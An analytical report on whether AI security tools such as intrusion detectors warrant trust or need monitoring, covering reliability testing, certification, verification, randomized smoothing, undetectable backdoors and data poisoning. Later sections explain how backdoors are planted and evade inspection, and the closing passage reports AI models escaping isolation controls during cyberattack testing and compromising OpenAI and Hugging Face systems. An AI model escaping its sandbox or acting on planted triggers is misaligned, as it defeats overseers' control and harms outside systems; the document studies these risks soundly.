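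These are differences of degree, however, and they do not always separate AI from other software. An evaluator could check a detector made of ten learned rules far more easily than an operating system with millions of lines of code. A more consistent standard would require control in proportion to how hard a component is to assess and how much damage it can do, whether or not it learned from data.

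Control also has to end somewhere, because a monitor is itself a component. If people could never delegate without control, every monitor would need another monitor. They can avoid this by making the monitor simple enough to assess. An evaluator can read and test a rule that blocks any quarantine of certain listed servers, so under step 1, people may leave that rule unsupervised. The hospital then has good grounds for trusting the rule, in the paper's sense, and uses it to control a detector it should not trust.

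### Do standards that aim at trust neglect control?

Step 6 is a claim about what standards contain. Taddeo and colleagues looked at efforts by the International Organization for Standardization, the US, China and the EU, and concluded that all of them sought to elicit trust in AI. The Oxford Internet Institute's *New approach needed for defining AI standards in cybersecurity, say Oxford academics* (2019), a press release about their article, went further, describing current standards as "trust" based and typically involving little or no control over how AI performs its tasks.

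This description is unfair to the EU's guidelines, which the authors single out as focused on trust. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) lists seven requirements that a trustworthy system should meet. One is human oversight, in which a person might approve each decision, supervise the system as it runs or keep overall command of it. The robustness and safety requirement includes a fallback plan, and the accountability requirement includes auditability. A detector would be unlikely to meet these requirements if nobody could lift its quarantines.

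The authors write that standards which seek to elicit trust "forgo monitoring and control of AI". This follows from how they define trust, but the guidelines use "trustworthy" for systems that people oversee.

The word "trustworthy" may still matter if buyers take it to mean that nobody needs to watch the product. Taddeo and colleagues cite no study of how buyers react to the label, so the size of this risk is unclear. *‘Trustworthy AI’ is not an appropriate framework*, a comment on the draft guidelines by AlgorithmWatch and a group of Swiss researchers, also rejected the phrase.

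A better defence of step 6 is that oversight can be too weak to count as control. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (2025) distinguishes decisions made while a system operates from later reviews of its past actions, which do not change its outputs. A yearly review of quarantines might count as oversight, but it would not bring a laboratory server back online the same night. The guidelines also came with a checklist that developers and users fill in themselves, so there may be no outside check that the oversight works.

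Outside checks may also be difficult. The EU's AI Act later made effective human oversight a legal requirement for high-risk systems. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that traditional compliance testing cannot easily handle this requirement, partly because the people overseeing a system must remain aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much. Step 6 would therefore be more accurate as the claim that standards call for control without ensuring that it works. That claim would still support changing the standards, but the change would be to require tests of the controls, and dropping the word "trustworthy" would matter much less.

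### Can evidence be too weak for trust but good enough for reliance?

Someone who cannot tell how often a detector will fail also seems unable to tell whether it is worth using with a monitor. If so, evidence that is too weak to justify trust is also too weak to justify reliance, and step 5 fails.

An example with invented figures shows how control can make a difference. Suppose the detector saves a hospital £60,000 a year in staff time but, without control, has a 1% chance each year of a serious failure costing £10 million. The expected loss is £100,000 a year, which is £40,000 more than the detector saves.

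Now suppose a monitor costs £30,000 a year and prevents 80% of the expected loss. The monitor and the remaining £20,000 of expected loss together cost £50,000, less than the £60,000 saved. The hospital gains £10,000 a year by delegating the task with control, although the detector itself is no better than before.

In general, let b be the yearly benefit, p the yearly probability of failure, L the loss from a failure, c the yearly cost of the monitor and e the share of the expected loss that it averts. The net result is

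b − pL without the monitor, and b − c − (1 − e)pL with it.

With the other figures unchanged, the result depends on p as follows:

| Yearly probability of failure | Net result without monitor | Net result with monitor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | +£40,000 | +£26,000 |
| 0.5% | +£10,000 | +£20,000 |
| 1% | −£40,000 | +£10,000 |
| 1.5% | −£90,000 | £0 |
| 2% | −£140,000 | −£10,000 |

Without the monitor, the hospital needs good evidence that the probability of failure is below 0.6%, but with it, evidence that the probability is below 1.5% is enough. Reliance therefore requires evidence, but weaker evidence than trust requires. In the table, trust is the better choice when the probability is below about 0.4%, because the monitor then costs more than the losses it prevents.

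Courts often make a similar comparison to decide whether someone was negligent. Under the Learned Hand formula, which the Harvard JOLT Digest discusses in connection with AI oversight, a party is negligent if a precaution would have cost less than the probability of the loss multiplied by its size. At a failure probability of 1%, a hospital that went without the monitor would be negligent under this formula, because the monitor's £30,000 cost is less than the expected loss of £100,000.

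The example assumes that the hospital knows how good the monitor is. With a 1% probability of failure, the monitor has to avert at least 70% of the expected loss for delegation to pay, which leaves little room for error in that estimate. If the monitor is a person, the share they avert can also fall over time. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) argues that people keep their ability to oversee a system by practising the work themselves, and that a better system leaves them less of it to do. If analysts who once averted 80% of the expected loss averted only 60% after two quiet years, the hospital would lose £10,000 a year even though the detector had not changed.

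Worse, if steps 2 and 3 are right, the hospital might be unable to put any useful upper limit on the probability of failure. Control can still help by limiting the loss. If fixed rules on quarantines kept the total yearly loss below £30,000, the detector would pay for itself and the monitor however often it failed. This works for wrongful quarantines, which a simple program can block, but no rule about quarantines limits what an undetected thief can take. For missed intruders, the hospital has to compare the detector with whatever it would otherwise use. A missed intrusion may be no worse than having no detector if the hospital keeps its other defences, but the loss could be much greater if it has dismissed its analysts to save money.

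### The case for certificates that produce trust

Some researchers want certification to aim at trust. In *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Digital Trust Council, 2026), Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues argue that independent certification can give people good reasons to trust an AI system. They start from the economist George Akerlof's "market for lemons", in which buyers cannot tell good products from bad ones that are advertised the same way. Buyers then discount every company's claims equally, so a company that spends more on safety cannot charge more for it.

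The authors argue that companies' own disclosures do not solve this. A company that documents its product's weaknesses helps its competitors and anyone who wants to sue it, so it has a reason to keep quiet. Buyers also cannot verify what a company discloses. The authors therefore want an independent body to evaluate the benefits and harms of systems in use and publish results that buyers can compare. This body would award certificates at several levels, with stronger evidence required for the higher ones.

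This fills a gap in the 2019 proposal, which relies on "reliable suppliers" without explaining how a customer would recognise them. Each hospital sees few serious attacks, so an independent body that gathered evidence from hundreds of them would also have a much better estimate of how often the detector fails in ordinary use.

The two positions are more alike than their wording suggests. Papakonstantinou and colleagues describe trustworthiness as a continuous property that depends on evidence from after deployment. They criticise existing assessments for focusing on tests before release, and note that some advanced AI systems can detect when they are being tested and change their behaviour. Papakonstantinou and colleagues would presumably welcome the constant monitoring that Taddeo and colleagues see as an alternative to trust, although they see it as a basis for trust.

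Their proposal is less convincing when there is an attacker. Good results in use are evidence about past behaviour, the kind of evidence that steps 2 and 3 call into question. A detector with a dormant backdoor could perform well at hundreds of hospitals and earn the highest certificate. Their evidence that certification would work for AI also comes mainly from comparisons with other fields. One is SOC 2, an auditing standard for how companies protect customer data, which spread because large buyers began to demand it. This shows that buyers can make a certificate common, but not that certified companies became more secure.

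A hospital could reasonably use such a certificate to choose between vendors and to estimate how many healthy machines the detector will quarantine in a normal year. The certificate would be a poor reason to remove the rule that protects the critical servers, because that rule guards against attacks no one has recorded yet.

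## Reliability as a measured quantity

Engineers define reliability as the probability that a system works without failure under stated conditions, for a stated time or number of demands. An estimate of how many healthy machines the detector will quarantine in a normal year is a claim about reliability in this sense. Taddeo and colleagues use the word differently, and a system could be "reliable" in their sense even if nobody had measured how often it fails.

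### What engineers measure

*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) uses different measures of reliability for systems with different tasks. For a reactor's emergency shutdown system, engineers use the probability of failure on demand, where a demand is one occasion on which the system has to act. For a system that controls a dangerous process continuously, they use the number of failures per hour.

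Suppose the detector decides once an hour, for each computer, whether to quarantine it. Each decision is then a demand, and the detector fails if it cuts off a healthy computer or leaves an infected one connected. The probability of failure on demand depends on the operational profile, the distribution of inputs in real use:

p = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + …

Here w is the share of demands of each type and f is how often the detector fails on that type. Suppose the detector gets 5% of decisions about large night-time transfers wrong, but only 1 in 100,000 of all others. At a hospital where such transfers account for 0.1% of decisions, p is about 1 in 16,700. At a second hospital that runs the same software, they account for 2% of decisions and p is about 1 in 990.

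A reliability figure depends on the user as well as the product. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) reports that GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one set of reading-comprehension tasks and 55.2% on another, and that changing only the assumed mix of the two substantially changed its estimated reliability.

Counting faults is a poor substitute for measuring reliability. In nine large IBM products, about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. Zhao calculates that removing a hundred such faults prevents 0.02 failures a year, while removing one fault that causes a failure every five years prevents 0.2.

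### Accuracy, robustness, resilience and safety

Accuracy is the share of correct answers on a set of tests. It matches the success rate in use only if the tests have the same mix of cases as real use, and even then it can mislead. In a hospital with 2,000 computers, a detector that makes 48,000 decisions a day and gets 99.99% of them right still makes about five mistakes a day.

Robustness concerns how a system behaves when something disturbs the input or the model. In one experiment that Zhao cites, changing the format of a prompt but not its meaning changed the accuracy of the language model LLaMA-2-13B by up to 76 percentage points. This is a serious lack of robustness, but its effect on reliability depends on how often users choose formats that lower accuracy.

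*Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (Chance, Abeywickrama and colleagues, 2023) cites a definition of resilience as the ability to recover from errors quickly and completely, while Taddeo and colleagues use the term to mean the ability to withstand attacks. A detector that crashes every day and restarts within a second is resilient in the first sense but not very reliable.

Safety differs from reliability because it depends on the harm that errors cause. A detector that keeps quarantining spare laptops by mistake is unreliable but hardly dangerous. Another might make only one mistake in a year, out of about 17.5 million decisions, but take the laboratory server offline during an emergency.

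### How many tests support a claim

Suppose an assessor draws n test cases at random from the operational profile and the system passes them all. A system with failure probability p passes one test with probability 1 − p and, if the tests are independent, all n with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The assessor can claim with confidence 1 − α that the failure probability is below p if

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ α, which means n ≥ ln α / ln(1 − p).

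For small p, this is about 3/p at 95% confidence and 4.6/p at 99%.

| Claim: failure probability below | Passes needed at 95% confidence | Passes needed at 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3.0 million | about 4.6 million |

The 95% confidence level means that a system with a failure rate at or above the limit would pass all the tests at most 5% of the time. It is not the probability that the system is good enough.

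A good system can easily fail such a test. At the first hospital, the detector's true failure rate is below 1 in 10,000, but it has only about a 17% chance of completing 30,000 tests without a failure. If the assessor decides in advance to allow one failure, the required number of tests rises to about 47,400, and the detector's chance of passing is still only about 22%. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) therefore limits both risks, accepting a bad system and rejecting a good one, when setting the number of tests for an AI system.

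The hospital may also want a stricter claim, such as fewer than one mistake a month on average. That requires p to be below 1 in 1.44 million, and showing this takes about 4.3 million passes. The hospital makes that many decisions in three months, but the vendor replaces the model every month.

### The limits of testing

Civil aviation uses much stricter targets, such as fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. In the early 1990s, Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* calculated how long it would take to test a system whose probability of failing on a ten-hour flight is one in a billion. Its mean time to failure is about 10 billion hours, so testers would have to run one copy for more than a million years, or 10,000 copies for 114 years, to expect one failure.

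Butler and Finelli also examined two shortcuts. One, the reliability growth model, extrapolates from how much a program improves as programmers remove its bugs. For one experimental program, such a model predicted that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs and that the last would take about 340,000 years to appear.

The other shortcut is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and take a majority vote of their outputs. The calculated failure rate is very low if the versions fail independently. But when John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Showing that joint failures are rare enough takes as much testing as it would without this shortcut.

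Systems that receive inputs slowly but can process tests quickly are an exception. If a system gets one input an hour and a test takes a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli's estimate falls from over a million years to about 32 years. The detector's vendor could replay recorded traffic faster than it arrived. But someone has to determine whether each answer was right, and investigating a possible intrusion takes much longer than replaying it.

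Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion with Bayesian statistics, in which an observer starts with a prior belief and updates it on evidence. If the observer starts with no useful belief and the system then runs for time t₀ without failing, the probability that it survives a further time t is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After 1,000 hours without failure, the system has a 50% chance of surviving another 1,000 hours, but only a 9% chance of surviving another 10,000. They allow that very reliable software exists, but argue that nobody can know a product is that reliable until it has had a great deal of use. They cite a British nuclear guideline under which engineers never assume a failure probability lower than 1 in 10,000 for safety-critical software, and they link it to the practice of adding separate safety mechanisms.

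In *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, Bishop agrees that testing can put an upper bound on the rate of unsafe failures, but not one tight enough for avionics. Most claims about an intrusion detector are far more modest, so these results do not rule out measuring its reliability.

### What prior evidence can add

An assessor usually knows something before testing begins, such as how carefully the vendor works and how its earlier products performed. Ordinary Bayesian inference requires a complete prior, meaning a probability for every possible failure rate, which is hard to justify. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) describes the method as updating the whole collection of priors consistent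 with those beliefs and taking the worst result, which is the lowest confidence that any of them gives after the tests.

Suppose the assessor is confident to degree a that the failure probability is no higher than a target t, and wants to show that it is no higher than a looser limit p. In the worst case, a system that meets the target only just does so, and one that misses it fails just more often than p, where it is hardest to expose. After n passes and no failures, the lowest justifiable confidence is

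a(1 − t)ⁿ / [a(1 − t)ⁿ + (1 − a)(1 − p)ⁿ].

Let t be 1 in 100,000 and p be 1 in 10,000. An assessor with 90% prior confidence in the target needs about 8,300 passes to reach 95%, while one with only 50% needs about 32,700. The comparison with 29,956 is rough, because confidence here is a degree of belief. Prior evidence can therefore replace a lot of testing, but only if it is strong.

Strong evidence of reliability is hard to get. If all of a vendor's last n products met their target and nothing else is known, the probability that the next one will meet its target is (n + 1)/(n + 2), by Littlewood and Strigini's formula. Ten successes give 11/12, or about 92%. This estimate holds only if those ten products were shown to have met the target and the new product resembles them.

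### Two kinds of mistake

*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) extended this method to a classifier that monitors a self-driving car and either allows its planned manoeuvre or intervenes. Like the detector, the classifier can intervene unnecessarily or fail to intervene when needed. The paper's targets and records are illustrative and do not come from a real product.

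Distinguishing the two types of mistake matters only after the classifier has made one, but then it matters a great deal. An assessor who records only "one failure" can regain 95% confidence after enough further successes, while an assessor who knows the type may never regain it. If she cannot rule out that a good classifier would almost never make that type of mistake, the worst-case interpretation of a single such mistake is that the classifier is bad.

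The assessor's confidence can recover if evidence shows that even the best classifiers sometimes make each type of mistake, but in one of Salako and Muhammad's cases this took about 10 trillion further decisions, a thousand times as many as when the assessor ignored the type of mistake. An assessor who merges the two types as a precaution can therefore become overconfident.

Intrusions are rare, which is one reason to measure missed intrusions separately from false alarms. If one decision in a million concerns an infected computer, a detector that never quarantined anything would have a 97% chance of passing 30,000 random tests without an error. To measure how often a detector misses intrusions, the assessor has to test it on a separate sample made up of intrusions.

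### The assumptions behind the numbers

The hospital generates 30,000 decisions in about 15 hours, but these are not 30,000 independent tests. Hundreds of computers may install the same update at once, and a detector that handles one correctly will probably handle the rest. Survey statisticians estimate the effective number of observations as n / [1 + (m − 1)r], where m is the size of each group and r is the correlation within it. If the 30,000 decisions come from 30 nights, with 1,000 decisions each and a correlation of 0.1, they count as only about 300 independent tests. They would support a claimed error rate of roughly 1 in 100, rather than the 1 in 10,000 that 30,000 independent tests would support.

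More data of the same kind may not help. Salako and Muhammad found that when an assessor has any doubt that outcomes are independent, a long run without failures first raises her worst-case confidence and eventually lowers it, because the run may only reflect a long quiet period. According to *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022), ignoring even slight correlations can, in the worst case, make claims dangerously optimistic. The vendor can reduce the problem by sampling a few decisions from each of many hospitals and dates.

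**A known operational profile.** The vendor sees traffic only from customers who agree to share it, and traffic from a hospital that sends large medical scans may be quite different. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026), which assesses groups of cooperating language models, estimates the profile from a usage log and gives a range for the share of each type of demand. Under a common setting of its method, a type of traffic absent from 98 logged demands could still have an estimated share of up to 2%. In the two-hospital example, a 2% share was enough to make the detector about 17 times less reliable.

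Drift weakens this assumption even if the profile was right at first. If the first hospital moves its backups to a cloud provider, its share of large night-time transfers might rise from 0.1% to 2%. Its failure probability would then equal the second hospital's, although the detector has not changed and the original tests were sound. Zhao recommends dating each profile and stating in advance which changes call for a new assessment.

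Monthly retraining undermines the assumption that the system stays unchanged. Salako and Muhammad say that their results hold only between significant changes, which include further training and new decision thresholds. Littlewood and Strigini similarly argue that earlier successes do not automatically carry over after a repair, because the harm from a bad fix has no upper limit.

The vendor could run the same 30,000 recorded tests on every new model. That would catch many regressions, but the recordings would gradually stop resembling current traffic. If the vendor also kept adjusting each model until it passed, the tests would no longer be a fair sample. Alternatively, the assessor could treat the old model's record as prior evidence, but would need reason to believe the new model is no worse.

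Measuring reliability requires someone who can correctly judge whether each quarantine was right. If that judge notices only a share s of the failures, a system with failure rate p has probability (1 − sp)ⁿ of a clean record over n trials, and the number of passes needed rises to about 3/(sp) at 95% confidence. Supporting a claimed failure rate of 1 in 10,000 then requires about 60,000 passes if half of the failures go unnoticed, and about 300,000 if nine in ten do. Analysts will hear about most wrongful quarantines through staff complaints, but a careful intruder may leave no sign, so a record that shows no missed intruders is weak evidence of reliability.

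Quarantining a computer also changes the evidence about whether it was infected. Salako and Muhammad note that if a car brakes and nothing happens, that does not show that braking was necessary. Likewise, a computer that the detector has cut off sends no stolen data, whether or not it was infected. An analyst has to examine the machine or use earlier records to reconstruct what it would probably have done.

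### Inputs that an attacker chooses

An assessor can often repair these problems with better sampling, wider margins or more careful investigation. The calculations also assume that inputs are random draws from the operational profile, whereas an attacker looks for an input on which the detector fails.

If the trigger for a backdoor turns up by chance in one decision in a trillion, the backdoor adds almost nothing to p, but an intruder who knows the trigger can use it every time. Similarly, a fault that ordinary use would trigger once in 5,000 years can cause a failure on the first day if an attacker finds it.

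A detector's failure rate on a random sample of past intrusions does not establish its failure rate against future attacks, because attackers can adapt to the detector and so change the mix of attacks it faces. An attacker who obtains a copy can also test it himself. If 1 in 10,000 independent variations of an attack gets past the detector, 30,000 attempts give him a 95% chance of finding at least one that does, by the same formula the assessor uses to calculate her confidence. The assessor therefore needs either a mathematical guarantee about the worst input or the results of deliberate attacks.

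## What can be established before deployment against an attacker

If the vendor could prove before a sale that no attacker's input would make the detector misbehave, a hospital would have little reason to pay for monitoring. Such proofs are more plausible than they may sound, because a trained model is a fixed mathematical function. A proof about that function holds for every input in a stated range, including those an attacker picks, so it doesn't depend on knowing the operational profile. It also stays valid as long as the weights don't change. The proof for the seL4 kernel already gives this kind of guarantee for ordinary code.

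Monitoring also costs money every year, its alarms may come after the damage, and the monitor is one more component to attack. The 2019 argument even allows for doing without monitoring if better ways of assessing AI components appear. How far this case succeeds depends on what researchers can prove about learned models.

### Formal verification

A neural network passes numbers through layers of simple units. In a common design, each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs that sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Formal verification uses a program to determine whether any input in a given set can produce a forbidden output. Usually the set contains everything within a chosen distance of one recorded input, and the forbidden output is any classification that differs from that input's.

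*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) distinguishes exact methods from conservative ones. An exact method always determines whether a harmful change exists. Each unit can be on or off, so a network with 100 units has up to about 10³⁰ combinations. Good solvers can skip most of them, but as of 2019 no exact method had worked on networks with more than about 100,000 unit outputs. Developers had to train networks of that size in a restrictive way to make them verifiable.

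A conservative method calculates outer limits on each layer's output. It either certifies that no harmful change exists or gives no result, and it sometimes gives no result even when the network is safe. Suppose two units both copy the same input, which lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and the network outputs the difference between them. The true output is always 0, but a method that tracks only the range of each unit calculates a range of −0.2 to 0.2, so it cannot certify that the output stays below 0.1. Conservative methods can handle larger networks, but they have not scaled to models with billions of parameters, according to *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (Li, 2026).

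Besides the model's size, verification is limited by the need to state the property precisely. For a small detector, a program could check that the score never falls when failed logins increase and everything else stays the same. It could not check that the detector flags every intrusion, because nobody has a formula that separates intrusions from ordinary traffic, which is why a learned model is needed. Verifiers therefore usually settle for showing that the model's answer stays constant near a known example. A model can pass this check and still miss an intrusion if it gives the same wrong answer for the example and everything near it.

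### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing gives a similar guarantee for models of any size. A program makes many copies of an input, adds random noise to each, and has the model classify them all. The most common answer becomes the final answer. A small change to the input hardly alters the mix of noisy copies, so it cannot easily change the most common answer.

Cohen and colleagues proved that the final answer stays the same for any change to the input smaller than

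R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

where

- R is the certified radius, with the size of a change measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each input number;
- σ is the standard deviation of the noise;
- pA is the probability that the model gives the most common answer to a noisy copy, or a lower bound on it;
- pB is the probability of the second most common answer, or an upper bound on it;
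- Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below 99% of the time.

With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01, the two normal values are about 2.326 and −2.326, and R = 0.25 × 4.652, or about 1.16.

The proof is based on the worst model that would still produce these probabilities. If an attacker shifts the input by a distance d, the noisy copies shift with it. With two possible answers, the share of copies that still get the original answer is at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − d/σ). In the example, this lower bound is about 63% for a shift of 1 and falls to 50% at 1.16, where a majority is no longer guaranteed. Cohen and colleagues also proved that nobody can certify a larger radius from pA and pB alone.

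The theorem's most useful feature for the case against monitoring is that it assumes nothing about the model. The guarantee holds even if an attacker trained the model, as long as the attacker can only make changes smaller than R.

Nobody can calculate pA exactly for a neural network, so a program has to estimate it from a sample. By the same formula as for failure-free tests, 688 noisy copies must all get the same answer to show with 99.9% confidence that pA is at least 0.99. For a detector that makes 48,000 decisions a day, guaranteeing every decision takes about 33 million runs of the model a day.

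Noise also makes the model less accurate. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, Cohen and colleagues' smoothed classifier labeled 67% of images correctly at σ = 0.25, and 49% correctly with a certified radius of at least 0.5. At σ = 1, it labeled 44% correctly, and 12% correctly with a certified radius of at least 3.

These percentages describe test images. Each new input has its own radius, which a program can calculate only once the input arrives. Before deployment, a vendor can therefore report what share of past traffic had a large enough radius, but this share depends on the operational profile, as accuracy does.

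### Why a radius fits security data poorly

Distance makes sense for photographs because a small change leaves the picture looking the same. Within a radius of 1.0, an attacker can change a thousand pixels by 8 brightness levels out of 255, which few people would notice. In network traffic, the size of a change is a poor measure of whether the attack is still the same. An intruder who copies files out over three weeks instead of one night produces very different connection records but steals the same files.

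The changes the radius covers also depend on an arbitrary choice of units, such as how many bytes count as much as one second. An attacker can alter some features at will and others not at all, and many features are linked. For example, a connection with more packets usually carries more data.

Programs are an even worse fit. Two malicious programs can do the same thing even if most of their bytes differ. Changing a single byte can also stop a program from running, so random noise would break most of the copies.

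Researchers have adapted smoothing to some of these problems. Ordinary smoothing certifies only a round region, in which every feature may change equally, but *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes variants that certify regions of other shapes. Li applied a related idea to intrusion detection by adding noise only to features that a remote attacker controls, such as packet sizes and the destination port, and not to features determined by the computer at the other end of the connection. Li chose the attacker-controlled features because, in a companion paper, changes limited to them had deceived detectors based on large language models more than 60% of the time on several datasets.

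Li tested two language models, each with about eight billion parameters, that read connection records as text. Li sought to certify their answers against an attacker who can change each controllable feature by up to 5% of its range. With 14 such features, the attacker can move a record by at most 0.05 × √14, or about 0.19, so a certified radius above 0.19 covers every change the attacker can make. On the CIC-IDS-2018 and HIKARI-2021 datasets, the models classified between 55% and 100% of test records correctly with a certified radius above 0.19, depending on the configuration.

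The models needed noisy examples in training to do this well. Without them, certified accuracy was 14–33% in three of four combinations of model and dataset, and 57% in the fourth. On a third dataset, RT-IoT2022, certified accuracy was at most 24% with the usual training recipe, but extra noisy examples raised it to 76% for one model and 69% for the other.

These results are encouraging, but they come from one researcher's experiments on recorded traffic, and 5% is a small change. The attack model in the companion paper also includes changes of 30%. Certifying 14 features against changes that large would require a radius of about 1.12, while the median radii that Li reports lie between roughly 0.45 and 0.96. The certificate also excludes features that an attacker can alter only through sustained behaviour, such as the overall rate of traffic, and slow data theft alters these features. The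 results do not apply to malware files, which have no comparable list of numerical features with known limits.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training, which Taddeo and colleagues wanted standards to require, makes a model harder to deceive without proving anything about it. The training program takes an example, searches for a small change that makes the model misjudge it, and adjusts the weights so that the model gets the changed example right. It repeats this many times, and because the weights keep changing, it has to search again each time. In symbols, the aim is to find the weights w that minimise

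the average of max L(w, x + δ, y) over the training examples

where x is an example, y its correct label, δ a change no larger than a chosen limit, and L a measure of how wrong the model is.

A program that found the worst permitted change to an example would establish a limit on the damage any permitted change could do. In practice, a program finds only the worst change its own search turns up, and a better search may find a worse one. As Cohen and colleagues point out, an unsuccessful search shows only that a particular attack failed. Adaptive attackers, who plan around a known defence, have defeated many published defences.

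A standard can still make good use of adversarial training by requiring a minimum strength for the simulated attacker, which would at least give buyers a baseline for comparing products. But the training covers only the kinds of change that somebody thought of. A detector trained against small changes in packet size may be no better at recognising an intruder who changes his working hours.

### Too many inputs to try

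A tester who can neither prove a property nor rely on training can't test every input instead, because there are too many. If each of 14 features can take only ten values, there are 10¹⁴ possible records, and a program that tests a million a second needs about three years to try them all. With 27 features, the largest number of controllable features in Li's datasets, it needs about 32 trillion years. The detector also scores a computer's traffic over time, so the real number of inputs is far larger.

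Testing a sample of inputs works well against widespread faults, but a backdoor may affect only a tiny fraction of inputs. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that some backdoors cannot be found even by examining the model itself.

Goldwasser and colleagues imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company is dishonest and returns a model that works well on every test, but the company keeps a secret key. With the key, it can get any application approved by changing a few insignificant details. The researchers proved two results about whether the bank could find out.

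The first proof applies to any model, and to a tester who can submit inputs but cannot look inside. The backdoor uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The backdoored model behaves normally unless an input contains a valid signature. Finding an input on which it differs from the honest model would amount to forging a signature, so the tester cannot detect the backdoor as long as forgery is infeasible. Even someone who has seen several backdoored inputs cannot make a new one without the key. The proof does not show that the backdoor would stay hidden from a tester who can examine the model's inner workings.

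The second result covers a tester who has the weights and the training data, but the researchers proved it only for two simple types of model, random Fourier features and networks with a single hidden layer. The dishonest company runs the prescribed training procedure on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers it uses. No efficient procedure can tell the tampered model from one trained honestly, assuming that certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. Nobody has proved those assumptions, but modern cryptography depends on similar ones.

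These theorems show that some backdoors can escape any feasible inspection, but not that every backdoor can, or that anyone has planted one in a security product. The second result is at most a warning about large language models, which are much more complicated than the models it covers.

Goldwasser and colleagues also describe their result as an obstacle to certifying robustness, but it is compatible with the guarantee from smoothing. The theorem rules out any efficient test that accepts every robust model and rejects every model with a backdoor, because such a test would tell the two apart. Conservative verification avoids this limit by also declining to certify some robust models, and smoothing avoids it by changing how the model makes its decisions. Smoothing can disable a backdoor, but only if the hidden change that triggers it is small compared with the noise. Goldwasser and colleagues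 warn that an attacker who knows how much noise the customer will use can prepare a larger change.

They consider two other remedies. The first is further training, but they proved that their signature-based backdoor survives it, so monthly retraining offers no assurance. The second is a cryptographic proof from the company that it trained the model as agreed, using random numbers it did not choose. Producing this proof takes considerably more computation than the training itself. The proof also works only if the customer already knows how the model should be trained, and a hospital buys a detector largely because it lacks that knowledge. The 2019 proposal for in-house development is more useful here than any inspection because it removes the outside trainer, but the hospital still has to trust the vendor.

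### How few poisoned documents suffice

An outsider who can only add examples to the training data has much less power than a dishonest trainer. Goldwasser and colleagues think backdoors from poisoned data are probably detectable. But for language models, the attacker needs fewer examples than researchers used to assume.

Earlier studies assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%, which is an enormous amount of text for a large model. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption. Researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the Alan Turing Institute and two universities trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, using roughly 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter. They also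 trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice that amount. For each of these eight set-ups, they added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data, and they repeated every combination three times, which made 72 models.

The backdoor was meant to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The measure of success was how much less predictable the model's text became after the trigger. On this scale, an increase of 50 meant that the text had visibly broken down. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size. With 100, the attack failed. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not protect them. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens for the 13-billion-parameter model, compared with 0.0035% for the smallest.

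The team found the same pattern when it poisoned fine-tuning, the later stage in which developers adapt a model to a task. This backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. In a separate experiment, a backdoor switched the model's output from English to German, and further training on clean data weakened it slowly and at varying speeds.

The study covers language models of up to 13 billion parameters and fairly simple behaviours, and the researchers placed the documents in the data themselves, so it doesn't show that 250 false records would put a backdoor in an intrusion detector. But it is a reason not to be reassured because only a small percentage of records is poisoned. If a vendor has 100 million training records, 250 of them poisoned, and inspects a random 10,000, the chance that the sample contains even one poisoned record is about 2.5%. The warfarin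 experiments required a much larger share of poisoned records, perhaps because that attack aimed to distort predictions for most patients, while a backdoor has to work only when the trigger is present.

### AI agents under test in 2026

Vendors increasingly sell AI agents, which are language models that run programs and use networks to complete a task. The detector's vendor might add one to investigate alerts. An agent can do harm even without an attacker, as several developers learned while testing how dangerous their models were.

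In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could carry out cyberattacks when running with reduced safeguards. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got around controls meant to isolate them from the internet. They then compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets. Most of the activity came from an internal research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol.

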